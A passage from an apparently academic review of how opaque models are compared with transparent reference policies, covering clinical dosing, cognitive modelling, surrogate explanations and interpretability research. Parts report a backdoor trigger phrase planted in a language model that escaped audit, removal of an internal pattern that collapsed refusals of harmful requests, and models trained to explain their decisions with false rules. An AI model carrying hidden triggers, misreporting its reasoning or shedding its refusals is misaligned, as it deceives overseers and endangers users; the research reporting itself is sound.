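The intervals overlap, and both include zero. If the two estimates were independent, their difference of 0.20 would have a standard error of about 0.14, so chance could easily produce it. This calculation is rough because both estimates come from the same patients. Still, the data give a doctor little reason to think the best policy would weigh blood pressure differently than her colleagues do. In these records, the clinicians' decisions depended much more on a patient's level of consciousness (coefficient −0.585) and blood lactate (0.426) than on how low the pressure was.

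Weisenthal (2026), in *An adaptive variance estimator for relative sparsity*, improves the plots that analysts use to choose $\lambda$. The plots show how each coefficient changes as the penalty grows, with a shaded band for its uncertainty. Once a coefficient has returned to its standard-of-care value, its uncertainty should match that of the standard-of-care estimate. The earlier bands did not account for this and could be badly wrong. The new estimator accounts for the selection of coefficients, which improves the bands near the standard of care in simulations and on the same hospital data. The paper has no new clinical result.

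Relative sparsity works only if the old and new policies are both weighted sums of the same measurements. A neural network does not qualify, because it has no single coefficient for heart rate that an analyst could compare with a clinician's. Many written guidelines do not fit either. A rule that always starts vasopressin above 0.25 µg/kg/min and never below it would need an infinitely large coefficient. When a plain weighted sum is too simple, Weisenthal and colleagues suggest adding terms such as the square of heart rate, then reporting which measurements are weighted differently. The method still produces a new readable policy, so it does not help a hospital understand a black box it already has.

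### Adding a learned correction to a rule

A residual design keeps the known rule and trains a model to correct it:

$$f(x)=\pi_0(x)+r(x)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the rule's output, such as a dose, and $r$ is the learned correction. In 2018, Tom Silver and colleagues, and separately Tobias Johannink and colleagues, used this design to train robots. An ordinary controller largely determined each robot's movements, and a neural network learned to adjust the controller's commands where friction or contact between objects made them inaccurate.

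A screen might show a doctor that the guideline recommends 500 ml of fluid and that the model adds 150 ml, but the doctor still wouldn't know why the model added it. If the correction comes from a neural network with 14 inputs, that network may be as hard to interpret as one that chose the whole dose.

An analyst can express any dosing model as a rule plus a correction, where the rule is the guideline and the correction is the model's dose minus the guideline's. She learns nothing more from this split than from running the two policies side by side.

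The design is more useful if the developer limits the correction. If $r$ can never exceed 100 ml in either direction, the model can't deviate from the guideline by more than 100 ml for any patient, and nobody has to search for the largest deviation. Even a small correction can reverse a decision when the rule's score is close to a threshold. The developer can also make the correction readable, as in the heart-rate example, where it adds 0.5 times the scaled heart rate to the log-odds.

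### Finding what a simple model lacks

Instead of restricting the new policy, an analyst can improve the old one. Cognitive scientists have a method for this because they often want a readable model of how people make decisions, and a neural network trained on the same decisions usually predicts them better. In 2020, Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths proposed *scientific regret minimisation*, which uses the network to find what the readable model lacks:

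1. Train a flexible model, such as a neural network, on a large set of human decisions.
2. Compare the simple model's predictions with the flexible model's.
3. Inspect the largest gaps and look for a pattern.
4. Extend the simple model to capture the pattern, then compare again.

The traditional approach compares the simple model with the decisions themselves, but random variation can produce large gaps there too. Suppose $m$ people face the same choice and each picks the first option with probability $p$. Let $y$ be the share who pick it and $h$ the share that the simple model predicts. The average squared gap is

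$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-h)^2\right]=(p-h)^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{m}$$

The first term comes from structure that the simple model lacks. The second is noise, and no model can remove it.

Suppose 1,000 choices are each put to ten people who are equally likely to pick either option. A simple model that predicts 50% every time is exactly right. Yet in about 109 of the choices, eight or more people will happen to pick the same option, so the observed share will differ from the prediction by at least 30 percentage points. If the set also includes one choice where the true share is 70% but the model still predicts 50%, the gap for that choice will be around 20 points. A researcher who starts with the largest gaps will therefore spend her time on the 109 that are due to chance.

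A flexible model trained on all the choices can learn from similar choices, so many of the accidents in individual choices cancel out. If it predicts about 50% for the first 1,000 choices and 69% for the last, the last now has the largest gap by far. The "regret" in the method's name refers to errors like this, which the simple model could have avoided. Agrawal and colleagues used the method on data from the Moral Machine, an online game that asks people whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. It led them to add moral principles, such as ones concerning age and sex, to a simple model of people's answers.

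The method relies on the flexible model being close to the truth. If $f$ is its prediction, the gap that the researcher sees is

$$f-h=(p-h)+(f-p)$$

The last part is the flexible model's own error. When there are too few decisions to train the model well, this error may be as misleading as the noise the model was meant to remove.

### A readable model that matched Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to avoid needing a large dataset for each new task. They built a model called Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on 10.7 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of training better than the established psychological models did in all but one of the experiments that allowed a comparison.

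The team then used Centaur to improve a simple model of one task. They call Centaur the "reference model", although it is the opaque one. In the terms used for guidelines and credit policies, the simple model is the reference policy and Centaur is the learned model.

Participants in the task chose between two products. Four experts had each rated both products as good or bad, and some experts were more reliable than others. The original study of this task had considered three strategies:

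- Add up the good ratings, giving more weight to more reliable experts.
- Count the good ratings and treat all experts equally.
- Follow the most reliable expert who rates the products differently.

Binz and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to explain the participants' choices. One of its answers combined two of the strategies: choose the product with more good ratings, and if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. They turned this into a formal model, which predicted choices better than any of the original three but worse than Centaur. On the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises extra parameters and for which lower scores are better, the new model scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

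To find out what was missing, they inspected the ten choices for which Centaur's prediction was better by the widest margin. In all ten, the participant had chosen the product with fewer good ratings, but a more reliable expert had liked it. People did not seem to save the reliable expert's opinion for ties. The team therefore replaced the either-or rule with a weighted average of the two strategies:

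$$\text{score}(x)=\sigma\,(x_1+0.5x_2+0.25x_3+0.125x_4)+(1-\sigma)(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4)$$

Each $x_i$ is 1 if expert $i$ rated the product good and 0 otherwise, with the most reliable expert first. The number $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly a participant favours the more reliable experts. The participant usually chooses the product with the higher score.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.7 and only the top expert likes product A, which gives it a score of 1. If the two least reliable experts like product B, it scores 0.86, so the participant will tend to choose A. If the second and third experts like B instead, it scores 1.13 and the participant will tend to choose B. The either-or rule would pick B both times because B has two good ratings.

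The new model's AIC was 71.7, about the same as Centaur's, and a person can apply the model with a calculator. But the evidence for it is weak. The experiment had fewer than 100 participants, and the team used only the tenth of them in the test set. The team also appears to have scored the model on the same people whose choices had led to it.

Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine simple strategies instead of weighing up all the ratings. The formula fits either explanation, because averaging two sets of weights produces another set of weights. With $\sigma$ at 0.7, the experts' weights are 1, 0.65, 0.475 and 0.3875, and someone who added up the ratings with those weights would make the same choices.

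Matching a learned model may also require a formula that is very hard to understand. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to write and revise short programs that predict choices. The system fits the programs directly to the data instead of inspecting gaps. The researchers tested it on five datasets in which people, rats, flies or monkeys learned which options brought rewards. On average, the best-fitting programs predicted choices about as well as neural networks, but by a standard estimate of the effort needed to understand code, they were nearly 13 times as demanding as models written by experts.

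The system then simplified the programs while keeping their accuracy above a chosen minimum. With the lowest minimum, the programs needed about a tenth of the effort of the best-fitting ones, and the researchers found them easy to understand. With the highest, the researchers often could not fully understand the programs. Of the 58 programs tested, 54 still predicted significantly better than the experts' models, which means the simplified programs kept much of the improvement.

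The readable programs also made predictions that the researchers could check. In a game where people chose repeatedly among four options, some programs implied that a high reward on the last turn makes people repeat their choice, but high rewards on earlier turns make them switch. A separate analysis of the same data found this pattern.

### When the gap comes from the training data

A flexible model can average out random noise, but it will learn any regular pattern in its training data, including patterns that come from how researchers collected the data. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) found signs of this in research on how people choose between gambles.

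They compared two datasets. In one, 446 people in university laboratories faced 150 pairs of gambles. The other, choices13k, came from workers on Amazon's online job platform and covered more than 13,000 pairs. A much-discussed 2021 study had trained neural networks on choices13k and reported that the networks predicted people's choices better than any existing theory.

If the larger dataset had captured how people choose in general, a network trained on it should also have predicted the laboratory choices well. The table shows the average squared error, multiplied by 100, in predicting the share of people who chose a given gamble. The error is measured on data held back from training.

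| Model | Error on laboratory choices | Error on online choices |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on laboratory choices | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| Network trained on online choices | 1.94 | 1.30 |
| BEAST, a psychological model | 0.98 | 2.53 |

Each network did much better on the kind of data it was trained on. The network trained on online choices was also worse than BEAST at predicting laboratory choices, despite having far more training data than the laboratory could provide.

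Thomas and colleagues then looked for features of the gambles that could explain why the two networks disagreed, much as an analyst looks for difference rules. The amounts and probabilities alone explained only 12% of the variation in the disagreement. Adding features from psychology and economics, such as the difference between the gambles' average payoffs, raised this to 58%. SHAP, an automatic attribution method, did not straightforwardly identify those features.

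The networks differed most when one gamble was clearly better. For example, one gamble pays $12, $14 or $96 with probabilities of 5%, 5% and 90%. Another pays $12, $90 or $96 with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 85%. For any amount, the first gamble is at least as likely as the second to pay that much or more, so economists say it dominates the second. The share of people who chose the dominant gamble was usually between 84% and 100% in the laboratory and between 62% and 97% online.

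One possible reason is that some online workers were guessing. To test this, the team took the network trained on laboratory choices and assumed that some people guess and that the rest choose less consistently than people in the laboratory:

$$p'=0.276\times 0.5+0.724\times\operatorname{expit}\left(0.624\,\operatorname{logit}(p)\right)$$

Here $p$ is the laboratory network's prediction and $p'$ is the prediction for online workers. The logit function turns a probability into log-odds, and expit turns log-odds back into a probability. The formula treats 27.6% of the workers as guessing and shrinks the log-odds for everyone else. If the network predicts that 95% of people would choose a gamble in the laboratory, the formula predicts that about 76% would choose it online.

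This change cut the network's error on the online test data from 2.77 to 1.53, not far from the 1.30 of the network trained on online choices. Some improvement was likely because the team fitted the formula's two numbers to the online data, but two numbers can't capture much by accident across thousands of gambles. The result does not prove that workers guessed, because another cause that pulled choices towards 50% could produce the same result.

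For scientific regret minimisation, this kind of noise is worse than the accidents in the example of 1,000 choices, because those go in both directions and cancel out, while guessing always pulls the share towards 50%. Suppose a simple model correctly predicts that 95% of attentive people choose a dominant gamble, and a network trained on online choices predicts 76%. This 19-point gap will be among the largest. A researcher who trusts it might add a principle that people often fail to notice dominance, when the real cause was inattention among some participants.

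She can guard against this by training a second flexible model on data collected in another way and keeping only the gaps that appear with both. She can also add guessing to the simple model before the comparison, to see which gaps remain. She then needs to test whatever she adds to the simple model on new people, preferably in a different setting.

The same problem arises with the pneumonia records, where the loop would probably have suggested adding the misleading pattern about asthma to a simple rule. More records from similar hospitals would only have confirmed the pattern.

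A treatment model needs a further check because it recommends what doctors should do instead of predicting what they will do. Suppose a committee compares the vasopressin model with its guideline and finds that most disagreements involve patients with high blood lactate. It could draft a new clause to start vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 µg/kg/min when lactate is high. If it adopts the clause only because the model recommends it, the agreement rate will rise, but that part of the guideline will be a surrogate for the model and so offer it no independent support. A trial of the clause could provide that support, and if the trial succeeded, doctors could apply the clause without the model.

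## Why a difference in decisions is not yet a reason

Doctors who added a lactate clause to a vasopressin guideline would still not know why the model treats those patients early. Whether comparing decisions explains a model or only describes what it does depends on how much two policies that make the same decisions must have in common, and on how much a disagreement reveals about its cause.

### The same decisions from different workings

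Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a surrogate must sometimes be wrong, because one that matched its model everywhere would make the model unnecessary. If the two agree on 90% of cases, the surrogate misdescribes the other 10%. A user can catch those errors by running both on the case in front of her. But this comparison won't reveal the fault Rudin considers more important, which is that a surrogate can make almost the same decisions as the model while using completely different features.

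Rudin's example is COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending. Most models that predict whether someone will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Age and criminal history are both correlated with race in the data Rudin has worked with, so a surrogate could reproduce many of a model's predictions with a rule based on race even if the model doesn't use race. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS does not seem to be linear, and Rudin thinks it may depend on race only through race's correlations with age and criminal history.

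An invented example shows how this can happen. A score depends only on age and is 10 at age 20 and 2 at ages 40 and 60. Two groups are equally large, but one is three-quarters 20-year-olds and one-quarter 40-year-olds, while the other is half 40-year-olds and half 60-year-olds. An analyst who fits a straight line for age, plus a fixed amount for group membership, will estimate that belonging to the younger group adds 1.7 points. This happens because the line falls too slowly between 20 and 40, and the group term makes up part of the difference.

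The mistake can also go the other way, with a model that uses a forbidden feature and a surrogate that doesn't. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that this is possible even when the two agree on every case. Let $x_2$ be the forbidden feature and $x_1$ a permitted one that always has the same value in the data. The model $f$ and the surrogate $\hat f$ are

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathbf{1}[x_2\ge 0],\qquad \hat f(x_1,x_2)=\mathbf{1}[x_1\ge 0]$$

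The surrogate has perfect fidelity and never mentions the feature that determines every decision.

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, extend the argument to every test that uses only inputs, correct answers and a model's predictions on the data available before deployment. Their proof compares a reliable model that ignores an input $v$ with a second model that is identical except that it gives $v$ a weight of $W$. Because $v$ is zero throughout those data, the two models produce the same scores and pass or fail every such test together. If $v$ becomes 1 when the models are in use, the second model's score shifts by $W$ and its decisions can change. In a simulation, the two models made identical predictions on the test data, but once $v$ was active, one was 82% accurate and the other 41%.

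The agreement rate is a test of this kind. Both models would agree with a clinical guideline on exactly the same patients, so the comparison could not distinguish the reliable model from the faulty one.

Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that detecting such a fault before deployment requires access to the model's internal workings. This conclusion is too strong if an analyst can choose her own inputs, because she could set $v$ to 1 and watch the score change. Wei and colleagues' search for the largest deviation would do this if its set of inputs included $v=1$.

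A language model with a secret trigger phrase is a harder case because nobody can test every phrase, and inspecting the model's internals may not reveal the trigger either. When Shakhovska and colleagues planted a phrase in a small language model, the model eventually gave the attacker's chosen answer for at least 99% of the texts they attacked. Their audit of the model's explanations missed the phrase because none of the audited texts contained it.

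Even testing a model on every possible input may not show how it works. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small networks to read six binary digits and track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 gave the same, correct answers on all 64 possible sequences. The researchers then copied the activity of some of a network's internal units from one run into another and checked whether the answer changed to match the first run. The smallest set of units for which it did so more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

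He and colleagues also calculate how many trials it takes to establish a claim about a network's workings. With an error rate of at most $\alpha$, the average number is at least

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

where $D^*$ is the average evidence that each trial provides against the closest alternative. The researchers built two noisy networks with different internal connections but identical responses after two steps. If an analyst sees only the input and that response, $D^*$ is zero, and no number of trials can tell the networks apart. Recording one internal unit as well provides about 0.18 units of evidence per trial, enough for odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

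### When a justification is enough

A rule can justify a decision without describing how the model reached it. If the guideline and the model both recommend vasopressin, the doctor has a reason to give it even if the model did not use the patient's norepinephrine dose. She still doesn't know why the model recommended vasopressin, but she doesn't need to know that for this decision.

In line with this reply, Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. In those terms, a comparison with a guideline summarises how the model's predictions relate to accepted practice, and the guideline provides the justification.

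The justification covers only cases to which someone has applied the rule. A doctor who has seen the model and guideline agree on 1,000 patients may stop checking the guideline. If the model actually follows an organ-failure score that usually rises with the dose, its decision will differ from the guideline's for a patient with a high score and a low dose. The doctor will miss this difference unless they apply the guideline to that patient too.

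A justification is also not enough when people have a right to know what the decision depended on. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must be able to tell the applicant the main reasons it relied on. It can't substitute a reason from a credit policy that played no part in the refusal. Likewise, if a law forbids the use of race, a lender whose model uses race breaks that law even when all the model's decisions match a lawful policy. An analyst could test for the use of race by changing only the applicant's race, or something closely related to it, and seeing whether the decision changes. Comparing the model with the policy on ordinary applications would not reveal it.

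Wang's hybrid rule sets avoid this difficulty for the cases that the rules cover, because there the rule itself makes the decision.

### How much depends on the reference

The amount of disagreement depends on both policies, so changing the transparent one can change it a great deal. The table shows invented results for 1,000 patients and three reference policies. The second policy is the guideline with one extra clause, which starts vasopressin from 0.20 µg/kg/min when lactate is high.

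| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | Patients | Model starts vasopressin | Guideline | Guideline with clause | Fixed threshold of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.25 | 400 | 395 | Start | Start | Start |
| 0.20 to 0.25, high lactate | 90 | 85 | Wait | Start | Start |
| 0.20 to 0.25, other patients | 110 | 6 | Wait | Wait | Start |
| Below 0.20 | 400 | 4 | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| **Disagreements with the model** | | | **100** | **20** | **118** |

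The clause turns 85 disagreements into agreements and five agreements into disagreements, so the disagreement rate falls from 10% to 2% of patients, although the model has not changed. Two analysts could therefore truthfully report different disagreement rates for the same model.

The lower figure means little if the analyst wrote the clause to fit the model. She could also write a separate clause for each of the 20 remaining patients. The disagreement would then be zero, but the policy would be tedious to read and unlikely to fit new patients.

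Reporting several references partly addresses this problem, because it shows how sensitive the result is and makes it harder for a developer to select a flattering comparison. But the choice of references still matters, especially if the analyst counts a decision as explained when it matches any of them. By that criterion, "always start" and "never start" would together explain every decision. The model's decisions differ from the guideline's on 100 patients and from the fixed threshold's on 118, but only nine match neither. Between 0.20 and 0.25, the two rules always give opposite recommendations, so one of them always matches the model. In that range the model treats most patients with high lactate and waits with most of the others, a pattern that neither rule describes.

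An analyst can limit this freedom by choosing the reference policies before she runs the model and by reporting each result separately, with the policy's length and origin. He et al. took a similar precaution when they studied how language models work, registering their claims and the number of trials they expected each to need before testing them.

Even several figures may not give people the information they want. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender but not earlier spells in jail or missed court dates. They wrote three sets of readable rules that imitated it. They showed each of 41 law students either the model's own rules or one of the imitations, and asked whether the student would trust the model enough to use it.

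| What the students saw | Agreement with the model | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender, jail and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with jail and missed court dates only, of the four | 98.2% | 88% |

The three imitations agreed with the model almost equally often but led the students to opposite judgements of it. This happened even though the researchers had told the students that the rules showed correlations, not causes. Each group had only about ten people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 10% and 88% is hard to attribute to chance.

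Six other participants could explore several explanations of the same model, including explanations of how it treated people of different races and genders. Only one of the six trusted the model. This is some evidence that several references help, although the result may be due more to their being able to ask about race and gender than to the number of explanations.

### Two reasons for the same departures

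A disagreement between the model and the policy is not necessarily an error, and it can have more than one explanation. Suppose a lender's model refuses 40 self-employed applicants whom the credit policy would approve. The model may treat irregular income as a risk, or it may penalise applications without a payslip, which none of the 40 included. Both explanations fit all 40 refusals, but they lead to opposite predictions for a self-employed applicant who attaches a payslip. The model will refuse her if the reason is irregular income and approve her if it is the missing payslip.

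The lender can test this by adding a payslip to each of the 40 applications and changing nothing else. If the refusals turn into approvals, the lender knows which input matters but still doesn't know why the model penalises a missing payslip. People who leave out payslips might default more often. Or one broker who never attached payslips might have supplied most of the bad loans in the training records. Either history could produce the same model, so someone would have to examine the training records to distinguish them, because further queries to the model couldn't. If the broker was the cause, there is no reason to apply the penalty to anyone else's customers.

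Rudin cites a neural network for reading X-rays that had learned to use a misleading cue, the word "portable" on the images. The word identifies the type of X-ray machine and doesn't describe the patient's body. An analyst who compared that network with a radiologist's checklist might have found that they often disagreed about patients X-rayed with portable machines. She could easily have concluded, mistakenly, that the network was detecting subtle signs of disease in people too ill to leave their beds.

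Defenders of comparison from outside can make a more modest claim. *BELLA* (2023), which presents a method for fitting linear surrogates, concedes that nobody can be sure which features contributed to a single prediction, because the model might have produced its answer at random. But if several similar cases receive similar predictions, it is reasonable to infer that their shared features may have contributed. By that reasoning, the 40 refusals point equally to self-employment and to the missing payslips. The comparison still narrows a long list of possible causes to two and provides 40 cases for testing them.

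Another response is to look inside the model, but several explanations can fit the internal evidence too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines networks small enough for every candidate explanation to be listed. Several circuits (subsets of a network's parts) could each reproduce the network's behaviour. A single circuit could have more than one interpretation, and several algorithms could match the same network's internal activity.

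Researchers can still establish narrower claims. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a way to check whether two networks follow the same algorithm without first identifying it, by comparing their internal representations. Other work concerns attention heads, the components through which a language model moves information between words. He et al. tested claims that a small set of these heads is enough to carry an answer, and established 220 of 223 in models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Several sets of heads may satisfy the same claim, so these results are compatible with there being many circuits.

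In five models that refused between 65% and 91% of harmful requests, He and colleagues also removed one pattern of internal activity. The models then refused at most 1.4% of the requests. The experiment shows that the refusals depended on this pattern, but it does not explain why a model treated one request as harmful and another as harmless, which is what someone whose request was refused would ask.

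### Tasks that no readable rule can do

For many tasks, such as replying to a complaint or summarizing a contract, no transparent policy that a person can apply by hand is good enough to serve as a reference. Even if one were, two good replies seldom have the same wording, so the agreement rate would be close to zero and uninformative. An analyst can only compare narrower decisions within the text, such as whether the model refused a request or offered a refund.

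Without a rule to start from, the analyst has to work out what rule, if any, the model follows. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works when a rule certainly exists. They trained 720 copies of a small language model, Google's Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, to make yes-or-no decisions about whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film or whether a request breaks a policy. Each case has ten labelled fields, such as a car's price and colour. Each copy learned its own randomly generated decision tree, which used one to four of the fields.

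The team also trained a third of the models to explain each decision truthfully, and another third to explain it with a false rule based on entirely different fields. The remaining models got no training in explanation.

The task was to predict a model's decisions from its answers to ten randomly chosen cases. One language model, GPT-5.1, read the ten answers and wrote a rule. Another, GPT-4.1, applied that rule to 90 new cases. In some tests, GPT-5.1 also received the model's own explanations or the output of a method that examines its internal workings. The table shows the average share of decisions predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

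| Information besides the ten answers | No training in explanation | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when it had learned to answer truthfully. Otherwise, the most useful methods were gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in each part of the input, and relevance patching, a related method. These added about three to five points. Circuit tracing and the other internal methods gave no reliable improvement. Zhong and colleagues found that the scores from most of these other methods depended more on which field was being measured than on whether that field affected the decision.

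The researchers also improved predictions without using the model's internals. They wrote an ordinary program that generated many decision trees, kept those consistent with the ten answers and took a majority vote. It correctly predicted 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% of decisions in the three settings, close to the results with gradients. The program had the fact that the rule was a decision tree built into it, and in this test that helped about as much as access to the model's gradients.

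The number of questions also limited every method. A tree that uses four fields has 16 leaves, so ten answers leave at least six unseen. For models without training in explanation, accuracy on these trees was 57.2% from the answers alone and 60.8% with relevance patching, not far above guessing. Relevance patching still helped to identify the right fields, even when GPT-5.1 could not recover the exact thresholds. With more questions, all the methods improved and the differences between them shrank.

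Pando therefore tests whether an analyst can discover an unknown rule from very few answers, which is much harder than checking a rule she already has. Zhong and colleagues kept only models that matched their planted tree on more than 95% of test cases. An analyst whose reference policy happened to be the right tree could confirm the match with a few hundred questions, without access to the model's internals. She still wouldn't know how the model reached its answers, and Zhong and colleagues do not claim that their models store the rule as a tree.

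A model's own explanation can supply a rule to check. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that language models' answers to altered versions of a question are easier to predict with such explanations than from the original answer alone. In a dataset about income, it found no sign that the models systematically concealed the influence of race, sex or age. Explanations were more often misleading about some features that take expertise to interpret, such as radiation therapy in predictions of whether breast cancer will return.

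An analyst can treat the explanation as a reference policy, apply it by hand to new cases and count how often its answers match the model's. A false rule with a 50% chance of matching each yes-or-no answer would match all of ten answers only about once in 1,000 attempts. The check was harder in Pando because each explanation gave only the conditions for one case, so GPT-5.1 had to piece the whole rule together. It is harder still for open-ended text. A model might explain that it apologised early in a letter because the customer sounded upset. Two people applying that explanation to the next complaint could disagree about whether that customer sounds upset, and neither could derive the rest of the letter from it.
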